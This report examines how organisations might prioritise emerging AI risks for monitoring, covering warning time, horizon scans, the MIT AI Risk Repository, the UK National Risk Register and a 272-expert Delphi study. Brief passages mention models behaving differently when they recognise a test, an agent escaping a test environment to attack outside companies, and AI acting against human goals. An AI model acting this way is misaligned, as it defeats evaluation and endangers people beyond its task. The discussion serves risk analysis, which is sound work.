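# Prioritising emerging AI risks for monitoring when capabilities change quickly

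## What is being ranked, and why speed matters

Risk monitoring means watching for signs that something may cause harm, early enough for someone to act. Those monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) include government institutes, the companies that build AI models, and organisations such as hospitals and banks that depend on software. None of them can follow every possible harm closely, because good tests take skilled people and time. They have to choose which harms to follow, and a sensible choice in March can look wrong by June because a company has released a new model.

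Most of the concern is with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as writing code and, increasingly, carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel of 40 scientists, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a yearly ranking of dangers will be out of date for part of the year.

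### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The basic terms come from the study of floods, earthquakes and other disasters. A hazard is something that could cause harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* includes human activity as well as natural processes in its definition, so a model that can break into computer networks counts as a hazard. Exposure means the people, organisations and systems that a hazard could reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would harm them. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, treats risk as the result of all three interacting, with people's responses also affecting the outcome.

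A case from computer security shows why harm requires hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In its discussion of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and other recent systems, the United Nations panel describes a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually good security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could remotely crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. The hazard is a model that can find such flaws and show an attacker how to use them. The exposure is every machine that runs the faulty code and accepts traffic from outside. The vulnerability depends on how much a crash would disrupt the owner's work. A firm with a spare machine loses a few seconds, while a clinic whose only link to its patient records runs through that machine may lose a day.

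The harm happens only when all of these conditions hold. If every owner installs a repair, the model has nothing to attack. If a crash does the owner no harm, the attack is only a nuisance. The machines had been exposed for 27 years, some of them presumably in places where a crash would have done harm. The new element was the ability to find the flaw, which human reviewers had missed all that time.

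Other fields use two of these words differently. Security engineers call the flaw itself a "vulnerability", and economists use "AI exposure" to mean how far AI could change a job.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability together determine both. A list of dangerous things that models can do is therefore a ranking of hazards. Turning it into a ranking of risks takes facts about the world outside the laboratory, which are harder to get. The definition in *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction (UNDRR), refers to people and property in "hazard-prone areas", which an analyst can count. An analyst can map the houses on a river's flood plain, for example,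 but there is rarely a similar map for software flaws.

An emerging risk is either new or changing so fast that past data no longer describe it. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, though they include some that already cause documented harm. Computer intrusion is decades old but fits the wider definition. CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The United Nations panel reports a best score of 83.1% for 2026 preview models, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Attack statistics from before that rise describe attackers who had much weaker tools.

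### From capability to harm

A dangerous ability does not cause harm merely by existing. The United Nations panel makes a similar point about economics. It distinguishes the technology from access, adoption, diffusion and, finally, economic outcomes, and says that access alone creates no economic value. The panel drew this sequence for productivity and jobs, but a comparable one works for harm, and it helps to ask who could notice anything at each step.

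| Step | What there is to observe | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do something dangerous | Test results | The developer, and outside testers whom the developer admits |
| People gain access to it | Release terms, downloads | Anyone, if the release is public |
| Someone uses it to do harm, or it acts unprompted | Usage records, suspended accounts, an agent's log of its actions | The company that runs the model; for a downloaded copy, only whoever runs that copy |
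| It meets an exposed target | Attempted break-ins, near misses | The target's own staff, if they are looking |
| Harm follows | Outages, losses, injuries | The victims, who may not know that AI played a part |
| Someone records the harm | Incident reports | Readers of the database or the press |

Access to information is most uneven at the earliest step. Developers know how their models did on internal tests, but according to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. So the first sign of a new hazard may be visible only inside one company for some time.

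Test results can also mislead. A model will score too high if it saw the answers during training, and may score too low if it recognises that it is being tested. Some problems do not appear in tests at all. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

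Once a model is in use, the company that runs it can study anonymised, aggregated usage data. The United Nations panel points out that developers have no common standard for doing this, and that the maker of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, may have no view of how it is used. Bengio and colleagues note that even on a company's own servers, a user can break a harmful task into small steps, which is sometimes difficult to detect.

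The last two steps, harm and its recording, are harder to track than they might seem. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, partly because few organisations report incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep public databases, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Until reporting is routine, the absence of a harm from a database is weak evidence that it did not happen.

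### Leading indicators and usable warning

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. The CyberGym score is a leading indicator for AI-assisted break-ins, and the number of hospitals that have lost their records to such break-ins is a lagging one. The label depends on whose harm is in question, though, because the first hospital's loss comes too late to warn that hospital but may be an excellent early signal for the next one.

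What a leading indicator is worth depends on two lengths of time. Lead time runs from the first detectable signal to the start of harm. Response time is how long it takes to put a protective measure in place once somebody has noticed the signal. The difference is the usable warning:

usable warning = lead time − response time

Suppose tests on 1 March show that a model can break into a common type of mail server, and attacks begin six weeks later, on 12 April. If the servers' owners need two weeks to install a repair, they finish on 15 March, four weeks before the attacks begin. If they need eight weeks, they finish on 26 April, two weeks after the attacks begin, so the usable warning is minus two weeks. The repair may still be worth making because it ends the attacks, but the signal came too late to prevent them. The signal is equally early and accurate in both cases.

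The calculation assumes that somebody notices the signal on the first day. If nobody reads the test result in an appendix for three weeks, the four-week margin shrinks to one week.

Response time also varies widely with the measure. A company can suspend an account quickly, while hospitals need longer to update thousands of machines. Parliaments need longer still. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Even a good signal is therefore no use for starting a new law if it arrives only six weeks ahead, but it can still help a regulator who already has the powers and only needs a reason to use them.

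Speed matters so much to the choice of what to watch because a capability jump, a large rise in ability from one model release to the next, can shorten the lead time without making the response any quicker. In one of the United Nations panel's examples, a model started from publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel and produced reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Owners who relied on the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first working attack to make repairs probably have less of it now.

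Developers can also lengthen the lead time by holding a model back between the first step and the second. According to the United Nations panel, they did this with the strongest cyber models of spring 2026, limiting access to selected organisations that used the models to look for flaws and repair them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. This protective work depended on a decision that private companies made using their own thresholds, without external verification. Holding a model back also works only until someone else releases one with the same abilities.

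### The evidence dilemma

Strong evidence of harm tends to come late. Test scores are available early but don't show whether anyone will be hurt, while well-documented incidents show this only after the harm has happened. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society open to serious damage.

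The United Nations panel describes the same choice: decide now with "insufficient scientific grounding", or wait until it may be too late to intervene. The two documents should not count as independent findings, because Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the first, co-chairs the panel behind the second, and the panel cites the earlier work on this point. In its press release on the panel's findings, the United Nations (2026) summarised the dilemma as only the danger of waiting. The danger of acting too early deserves equal attention because it is also real. Some governments attached safety duties to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then learned to raise a model's ability by giving it more computing power when it answers, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, may weaken such thresholds.

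Usable warning measures how severe the dilemma is, because it is the time a decision-maker has to find out whether a signal is real. In the mail-server case, a two-week repair leaves four weeks for more tests and second opinions before work has to start. An eight-week repair should have started two weeks before the signal existed, on no specific evidence. The dilemma is therefore worst for slow measures, and anything that speeds up the response also leaves more time to gather better evidence.

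Cheap, reversible measures also ease the dilemma, because a mistake does less harm. In 2025 several developers had no proof that their new models would help novices make biological weapons but could not rule it out, so they released the models with additional safeguards. The United Nations panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and puts its hopes in more realistic tests, research into what goes on inside models, and continuous measurement after release. These could all provide good evidence sooner, but they would not speed up a slow response.

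### Five ways to choose

There are roughly five approaches to deciding which AI risks to monitor. The most familiar is to rank risks by likelihood and severity, often in a risk register, which is a maintained list with a rating, an owner and planned measures for each entry. A second is to watch capabilities first and agree beforehand what a developer must do when a model reaches a given level. A third is to watch incidents and misuse, on the grounds that these show what people and systems actually do. A fourth, favoured by people who doubt that anyone can rank such risks finely, is to prepare broadly, with sturdier infrastructure and institutions able to respond to many kinds of shock. The fifth is to rank risks by what a warning would change, giving the closest attention to hazards where an early signal would lead somebody to act differently and in time.

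Many organisations mix these approaches, and Bengio and colleagues describe elements of most of them in current use. Their supporters' disagreements are largely factual, about how much warning comes before harm and whether anyone can tell beforehand who is exposed. Watching incidents may be enough if minor ones usually come months before serious ones, but it is clearly not enough if the first incident can also be the worst. In that case, the choice is between tests of capability and defences that are already in place. A severity rating can only be as accurate as the available knowledge of who is exposed.

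## Finding hazards that are not yet on any list

Most of these approaches start from a list of hazards, so a hazard that nobody has listed gets no rating, test or owner. Such gaps are common in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and says that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

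Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of hazards that nobody is managing yet, which practitioners call "weak signals". A weak signal could be an odd laboratory result or a small change in a company's rules. Conservation biologists and bioengineers have used the method for years and publish their scoring rules, so others can see how it works.

### How a scan works

*The Futures Toolkit*, a guide from the UK Government Office for Science, lists horizon scanning and the Delphi technique as separate tools for asking what is changing. In a Delphi exercise, experts score a set of items anonymously, discuss them, and then score them again. The bioengineering scans run from Cambridge combine the two.

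*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes a scan whose organisers asked 38 participants from six continents for two to five issues each that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large impact. Merging duplicates left 83 issues.

The issues have to be about equally specific. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, who ran the previous scan, warn in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017) that broad topics typically score higher than narrow ones because they include so much, even though they are too vague to help with decisions. So they showed participants one topic at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research", meaning research that can serve good or harmful ends, was too broad, a single symposium about pausing one type of dual-use research was too narrow, and the changing regulation of that type was about right.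 An equivalent for AI might be "agents that attack outside companies during a security test", which is narrower than "AI and cybersecurity" but broader than any one incident.

In the 2020 scan, each participant then privately gave every issue a score from 0 to 1,000, without using any number twice. This single score combined plausibility, novelty and impact. Participants also answered yes or no to whether they had heard of the issue before. Some people mark generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted the results to z-scores:

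z = (score − that participant's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of that participant's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores are spread. Suppose one participant's scores average 800 with a standard deviation of 50, and another's average 400 with a standard deviation of 200. If the first gives an issue 850 and the second gives it 600, both z-scores are 1, because each scored the issue one standard deviation above their own average. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 41.

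At least two participants then researched each remaining issue as "cynics". In October 2019, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The person who proposed an issue could not speak about it until three others had. Participants then scored the issues again, still anonymously, and the 20 with the highest z-scores made the final list. Kemp and colleagues published the 20 without ranking them, to avoid a false sense of precision.

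Eleven of the top 20 after the second round, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. Some of the difference may reflect who voted, since 13 people missed the workshop, including the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. Even where discussion did change minds, it may not have improved the ranking.

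Averaging tends to eliminate unusual ideas, and both scans had ways to protect them. In 2017, participants could keep issues that were about to be dropped, and they kept two. In 2020, the organisers secretly asked two people to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, compared with about a quarter of all 83 issues.

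Kemp and colleagues considered asking for separate scores for plausibility, novelty and impact, but decided that this would burden participants for little benefit. For AI monitoring, the extra work is probably worthwhile, because a combined score can be the same for an unlikely catastrophe and a likely nuisance, even though an organisation would respond to them differently.

Including novelty in the score can also give a low score to a familiar hazard, such as computer intrusion, even if it had suddenly become much worse. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, the lowest score, 1, could mean either that an issue was unlikely to have much effect or that it was well known. A scan is a good way to add hazards to a list, but we should not use its scores to prioritise them.

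The short list then has to go to someone who must respond to it. Wintle and colleagues call a scan only a first step that should ideally lead to work on how a particular agency might act. A scan of Antarctic science, for example, became the basis for roadmaps that national programmes used to guide investment. The bioengineering lists were addressed to researchers, businesses and policymakers in general, none of whom had to reply. An AI scan could go to a named official who has a deadline to assign each hazard to someone or explain why not.

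The slow pace of horizon scanning is harder to fix. Kemp and colleagues published their list more than seven months after the workshop and planned to repeat the exercise every three years. That may be often enough for gene-edited crops, but at the pace the United Nations panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI systems can finish would have doubled at least once between the workshop and publication. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises keeping horizon scanning open-ended so that the information stays fresh. For AI, this could mean collecting signals continuously and scoring them monthly.

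### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Another way to find missing hazards is to read other people's lists. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which lists 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain how they built the repository. They searched academic databases, using rules set in advance about which documents to include. They then asked those documents' authors to suggest others, and followed citations backwards and forwards. The first round produced 43 documents, from which they copied each risk as the source presented it.

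The team started with the existing classification that fitted best and tried to place every risk in it. Whenever a risk did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. They ended up with seven domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. A second classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The team still adds material. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories.

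The repository is most useful for finding gaps in an organisation's own list. In the earlier version, the average document mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and no document mentioned them all. An organisation that adopted a single published framework would therefore probably overlook most kinds of risk. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of documents and risks from interactions between AI systems appeared in 5%, but these figures measure how many people had written about each risk, not how dangerous it is.

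A hazard also enters the repository only after someone has noticed it and put it in a framework, and the MIT team has found that framework and classified its contents. Even a hazard that seems to have a place in the repository may be hard to recognise there. The table compares three hazards with the repository's closest subdomain descriptions.

| Hazard | Closest subdomain | What the description covers |
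|---|---|---|
| AI-run network intrusion | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | AI-written malware, but not an AI system that runs the whole attack |
| Delusions reinforced by a chatbot | Overreliance and unsafe use | Emotional dependence and misplaced trust, but not delusions |
| An agent that leaves a test environment and attacks outside companies | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that seek power or spread by themselves, but not escapes from tests |

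Individual entries are more specific than these descriptions and may match the problem more closely, but a developer who read only the third description would have had no particular reason to check the barriers around its test systems. The timing categories also draw attention away from the problem. Slattery and colleagues report that the source documents placed 62% of the risks after deployment and only 13% before it, but an agent that attacks a company during a test may do so before its developer has released it.

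### Hits, misses and false alarms

Hindsight bias makes it easy to overrate old forecasts. Once people know what happened, they tend to believe it was more predictable than it really was. Someone who has just heard about an attack by an AI agent may treat a vague old sentence about automated hacking as a prediction of it, and overlook nearby sentences about things that never happened.

It is unfair to fault a forecast for missing hazards outside its subject. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers deliberate misuse, which includes criminals using AI tools to break into networks. It does not include a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions, because nobody intends harm, or an attack that an agent starts without instructions. It would still be fair to criticise a government that relied on a report about misuse as its only scan for hazards.

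A proper test needs rules that someone has fixed before looking at the outcomes. They should say how specific a match has to be and by what date the hazard must appear. A listed hazard that appears in time is a hit, and one that does not is a false alarm. A hazard that appears without having been on the list is a miss. Two standard measures follow:

precision = hits ÷ all hazards on the list

recall = hits ÷ all hazards that appeared

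Suppose a scan lists 20 hazards. Within three years, five of them appear, along with three others that were not on the list. Precision is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, and recall is 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%. Those could be good results if false alarms take little effort to check and a miss would be very harmful. The score should also include lead time, since a correct warning can still come too late. Even with good scoring rules, a warning that leads someone to prevent the harm will look like a false alarm.

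How strictly alerts are matched to later events can determine how accurate a scanning method appears. *C-Unseen* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2026) tested several automatic scanning methods on the history of OpenAI. BEAM, an older method, raised 19 alerts. When an alert had to share only one key word with the facts leading up to a later event, 79% of the alerts counted as correct. That fell to 5% when two shared words were required and to zero with three.

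### The record of expert scans

Few expert scans have been tested in this way. Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found a long-running Delphi exercise on health care was accurate on 14 of 18 issues, a precision of 78%. That figure doesn't account for important developments the experts failed to list. Scans are also hard to compare because, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out, there is no standard guidance on how to report them.

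Kemp and colleagues also say that conservation scans picked out microplastics, cultivated meat and the use of gene editing against invasive species about six years before these drew public attention. These are three selected successes, and a full count would include every other issue on the same lists. Specialists may also have started to worry well before the public noticed.

The 2017 bioengineering list identified an important issue but misjudged when it would matter. One of its 20 issues was "platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics". Kemp and colleagues note how significant this became with COVID-19, when developers based many vaccine candidates on platforms built for other diseases. The 2017 participants had put the issue among those most relevant in more than ten years' time, but the pandemic came little more than two years after they published the list. An agency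 that had planned around their date would have been badly unprepared.

A scan also depends on what its participants know. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that theirs included too few people from industry, local communities and government. A panel of academics could follow the scoring rules and still miss an AI hazard that had shown up only in a developer's internal tests.

### Language models as scanners

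Much of the work in a horizon scan is reading, which language models do quickly. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* compares automated and expert scanning. Automated searches are systematic and cover more material, but they depend on well-chosen keywords, and people have to filter the results. Experts can contribute information that is not yet online and recognise issues that have no keyword. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) suggests that using language models for the filtering could improve work savings by a further 18% to 41% on the most difficult document collections, though it calls for more tests under realistic conditions.

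Picking out the right signals is much harder. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on research topics that were prominent by 2024, such as large language models. Given the name of a topic, the systems had to name the little-known lines of research, already visible by the end of 2023, that later became central to it. The researchers had identified 66 of these signals from publication records and checked them by hand. The best system, DeepSeek-R1, scored 10.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Its ten most confident suggestions for each topic and type of signal included 18.5% of the signals on average.

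Some of the apparent false alarms may have been good suggestions. Two people independently checked 100 of them and judged 57% and 49% to be plausible, so the F1 score probably understates what the systems can do. But the test was easier than a real scan because the systems were given the topics that had become prominent. Some of the models had also trained on text from after 2023 and may have reproduced answers from their training data. More searching helped only up to a point. One system covered 6.6% of the signals with no searches, 18.2% with up to eight rounds and 10.4% with no limit. Newer models may do better, although Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between a system's general capability and its score.

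Lairgi and colleagues got better results in a much smaller test. Their method uses a language model to summarise each year's facts about OpenAI and pick out any that conflict with the main story. It raises an alert if facts from a later year continue the same conflict. They give the example of OpenAI quietly removing "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, about a year and a half before it won a US defence contract. Under the strictest matching rule, the method detected an average of 4.2 of the five major events, on average one year ahead. Only 16% of its roughly 50 alerts were correct.

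Five events at one company are too few to show how well the method would work elsewhere, and the test relied partly on hindsight. The researchers started with events they knew had happened, and added by hand 16 earlier facts that were missing from Wikipedia, their main source. When they replaced the names with invented ones to check whether the model was relying on its memory of OpenAI, F1 under the strictest rule fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The facts also came in yearly batches, so the test cannot show whether the method would detect a hazard that developed within weeks.

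At that precision, a monitoring team would get about five false alarms for every correct alert. That many may be acceptable if each takes only a few minutes to dismiss, but would be far too many if every alert required a new round of safety tests.

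## Ranking by likelihood and severity

Once a scan has produced a list of hazards, the usual way to choose among them is to estimate how likely each one is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then give most attention to those that score high on both. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends multiplying likelihood by impact and spending effort in proportion to the result, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*:

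expected harm = likelihood × severity

A 10% chance of losing £50 million has an expected cost of £5 million. A 1% chance of losing £1 billion has an expected cost of £10 million, so it deserves about twice the effort even though it is a tenth as likely.

### The case for a written ranking

Supporters of this approach point out that an organisation with limited money and staff can work on only some risks, so it ranks them in practice even without a formal ranking. That informal ranking may depend on what is in the news or which manager complains the most.

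A written rating is much easier to challenge than an unwritten hunch. If a bank's risk register lists a 2% chance of a serious AI-assisted break-in, a security engineer can argue for 10% and cite test results. A common scale also lets a hospital compare a flood with a network intrusion, which different people would otherwise handle from separate budgets.

Ziosi and colleagues add that risk management helps organisations track and verify their efforts to reduce risks. If a hospital's risk rating stays the same after a year of improving its backups, the hospital should re-examine either the backups or the rating.

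Rough ratings are enough to separate a hazard that could kill thousands of people from one that would only embarrass an organisation, and that alone may shorten a long list considerably.

### What a register entry holds

A risk register records each rating and the reasoning behind it. This invented entry is for a group of nine hospitals.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Criminals use an AI agent to break into hospital networks |
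| Scenario | All nine hospitals lose access to patient records for two weeks |
| Likelihood | 1–5% within two years |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Owner | The group's head of IT |
| Measures in place | Offline copies of all records, updated nightly |
| Planned measures | A drill in working from paper records, by June |
| Assumption | Attackers need at least 14 days to exploit a newly announced flaw |
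| Review | At once, if a test shows an AI model doing it faster |

The owner matters because people tend to neglect a risk that everyone is responsible for. The last two rows matter most when capabilities change quickly, because staff can use them to see when the rating no longer holds.

### How the UK rates national risks

The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, is one of the best-known examples of ranking risks by likelihood and severity. The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that each risk belongs to a department or another government body, which estimates the likelihood and impact itself. Outside review is important because a department may have reasons to play down a risk that it would have to pay to reduce. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) explains that panels from industry, charities,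 universities and local bodies review the risks alongside the government's own specialists.

For each hazard, officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms.

They then place the scenario in one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. Two risks in the same middle band can differ almost fivefold in likelihood. They score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The pandemic scenario scores 5 for impact and falls in the 5–25% band.

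Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but that of malicious acts such as cyber attacks over only two, because malicious threats can change much faster. This makes the likelihood scores harder to compare. An attack with a 10% chance over two years would get the same score as a flood with a 10% chance over five. But if the chance of an attack stays steady, it is about 23% over five years (1 − 0.9^2.5), more than twice the chance of the flood.

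AI also makes accidents harder to distinguish from attacks. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network without instructions, nobody may have intended harm, which would suggest a five-year rating. Yet the agent's abilities could change as fast as any criminal's. The phrase "highly unlikely extremes" is similarly hard to apply, because an official who reasonably leaves out a scenario as far-fetched one year may have to include it after the next model release.

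### AI in the 2026 register

The UK government published the latest edition of its National Risk Register on 14 July 2026. It covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios, and Defence Online (2026) reports that seven are new. The new risks include a cyber attack on water infrastructure, one on data infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure". Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties.

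None of the seven is a risk from AI as such. The UK Government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or people's way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which the government assesses separately from sudden emergencies. Whenever officials update the main register, the owner of each risk must show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out.

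There is a good argument for recording AI's effects under existing hazards. AI can worsen fraud, intrusion and disinformation at the same time, and a single "AI" entry would hide the differences between them. But a harm that arises only because of AI has no existing entry to go under.

In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the technology department's separate AI risk register already includes them. He did not say how that register rates them, so his answer gave outsiders no rating to dispute. The guide's account of the new risks published in July does not mention any such scenario.

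The UK government has sped up its revisions. Three years separated the 2020 and 2023 editions, and the 2023 edition drew on an internal assessment completed in 2022. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) followed 18 months later and announced a "dynamic" process in which officials reassess risks more regularly. At the recent pace, the length of software tasks that AI systems can finish doubles at least twice in 18 months.

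Some additions also come well after the event that prompted them. The new entry on digital resilience failure builds on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, two years earlier. The government may have acted on those lessons long before it published the entry, but a business that relied on the public register would have had to wait for the entry.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues made the largest recent attempt to rank AI risks. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The team used the Delphi method in three online rounds between September and November 2025, showing participants the group's ratings and reasons before each new round. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design,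 but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis.

Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

| Level | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
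| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A harm could also count as catastrophic without deaths or financial losses on this scale, for example if democracy collapsed worldwide. There is a gap between the top two levels, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. The researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

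The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept the second description brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five of them, and no risk fell below 5%. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

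| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

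"Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Neither was in the top five for severity under business as usual. A government that expects reasonable safeguards would therefore get a different list from one that expects none.

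The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, with a "vulnerability" score that included exposure. AI users and members of the public affected by AI scored 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Companies that provide computing power and data mostly scored 2. The experts gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

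The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. Health care scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Food services, agriculture and manufacturing scored lower, at 2 to 3. The experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings for groups of people and organisations, but on only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

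These scores only help a little in deciding what to monitor. If the public is highly vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, scores for public vulnerability don't help rank them. The sector ratings are more useful, because a financial regulator can see that fraud and weaknesses in AI systems' own security deserve particular attention. But a single rating for health care covers both a large hospital with a security team and a clinic with one part-time technician.

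### Why the top ranks cannot be separated

Three risks tie at 3.49 and a fourth is 0.02 behind. The catastrophe estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks differ by half a percentage point, but each has a confidence interval about ten points wide. These intervals show roughly how far the average might have moved if the researchers had surveyed a different group of similar experts. The order at the top could easily have changed with another group.

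The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system acting against human goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Some categories may also have scored higher because they are broad, a problem also seen in the bioengineering scans. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes everything from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone criminal's malware.

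The ranking also depended on how the experts were asked. When they all picked the three risks that worried them most, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts agreed somewhat but were far from a consensus. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this poll but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since every expert could pick any risk in the poll but rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

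The study gives some support for sorting risks into broad groups, but a half-point difference does not justify giving dangerous capabilities a larger monitoring budget than cyberattacks.

### Beliefs, not measured frequencies

Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Nobody can check this for catastrophes that have never happened, and the participants were specialists in AI risk with no established record as forecasters. Some had also put themselves forward for the study, and may worry more than their colleagues. The confidence intervals do not account for these problems. If the whole field is too pessimistic, a larger sample would narrow the intervals without correcting the bias.

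Other forecasts give some idea of the uncertainty. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths rather than one million, so the figures are not directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is a wide margin for a ranking, since a 21% risk and a 2.1% risk belong in different bands on the UK's scale.

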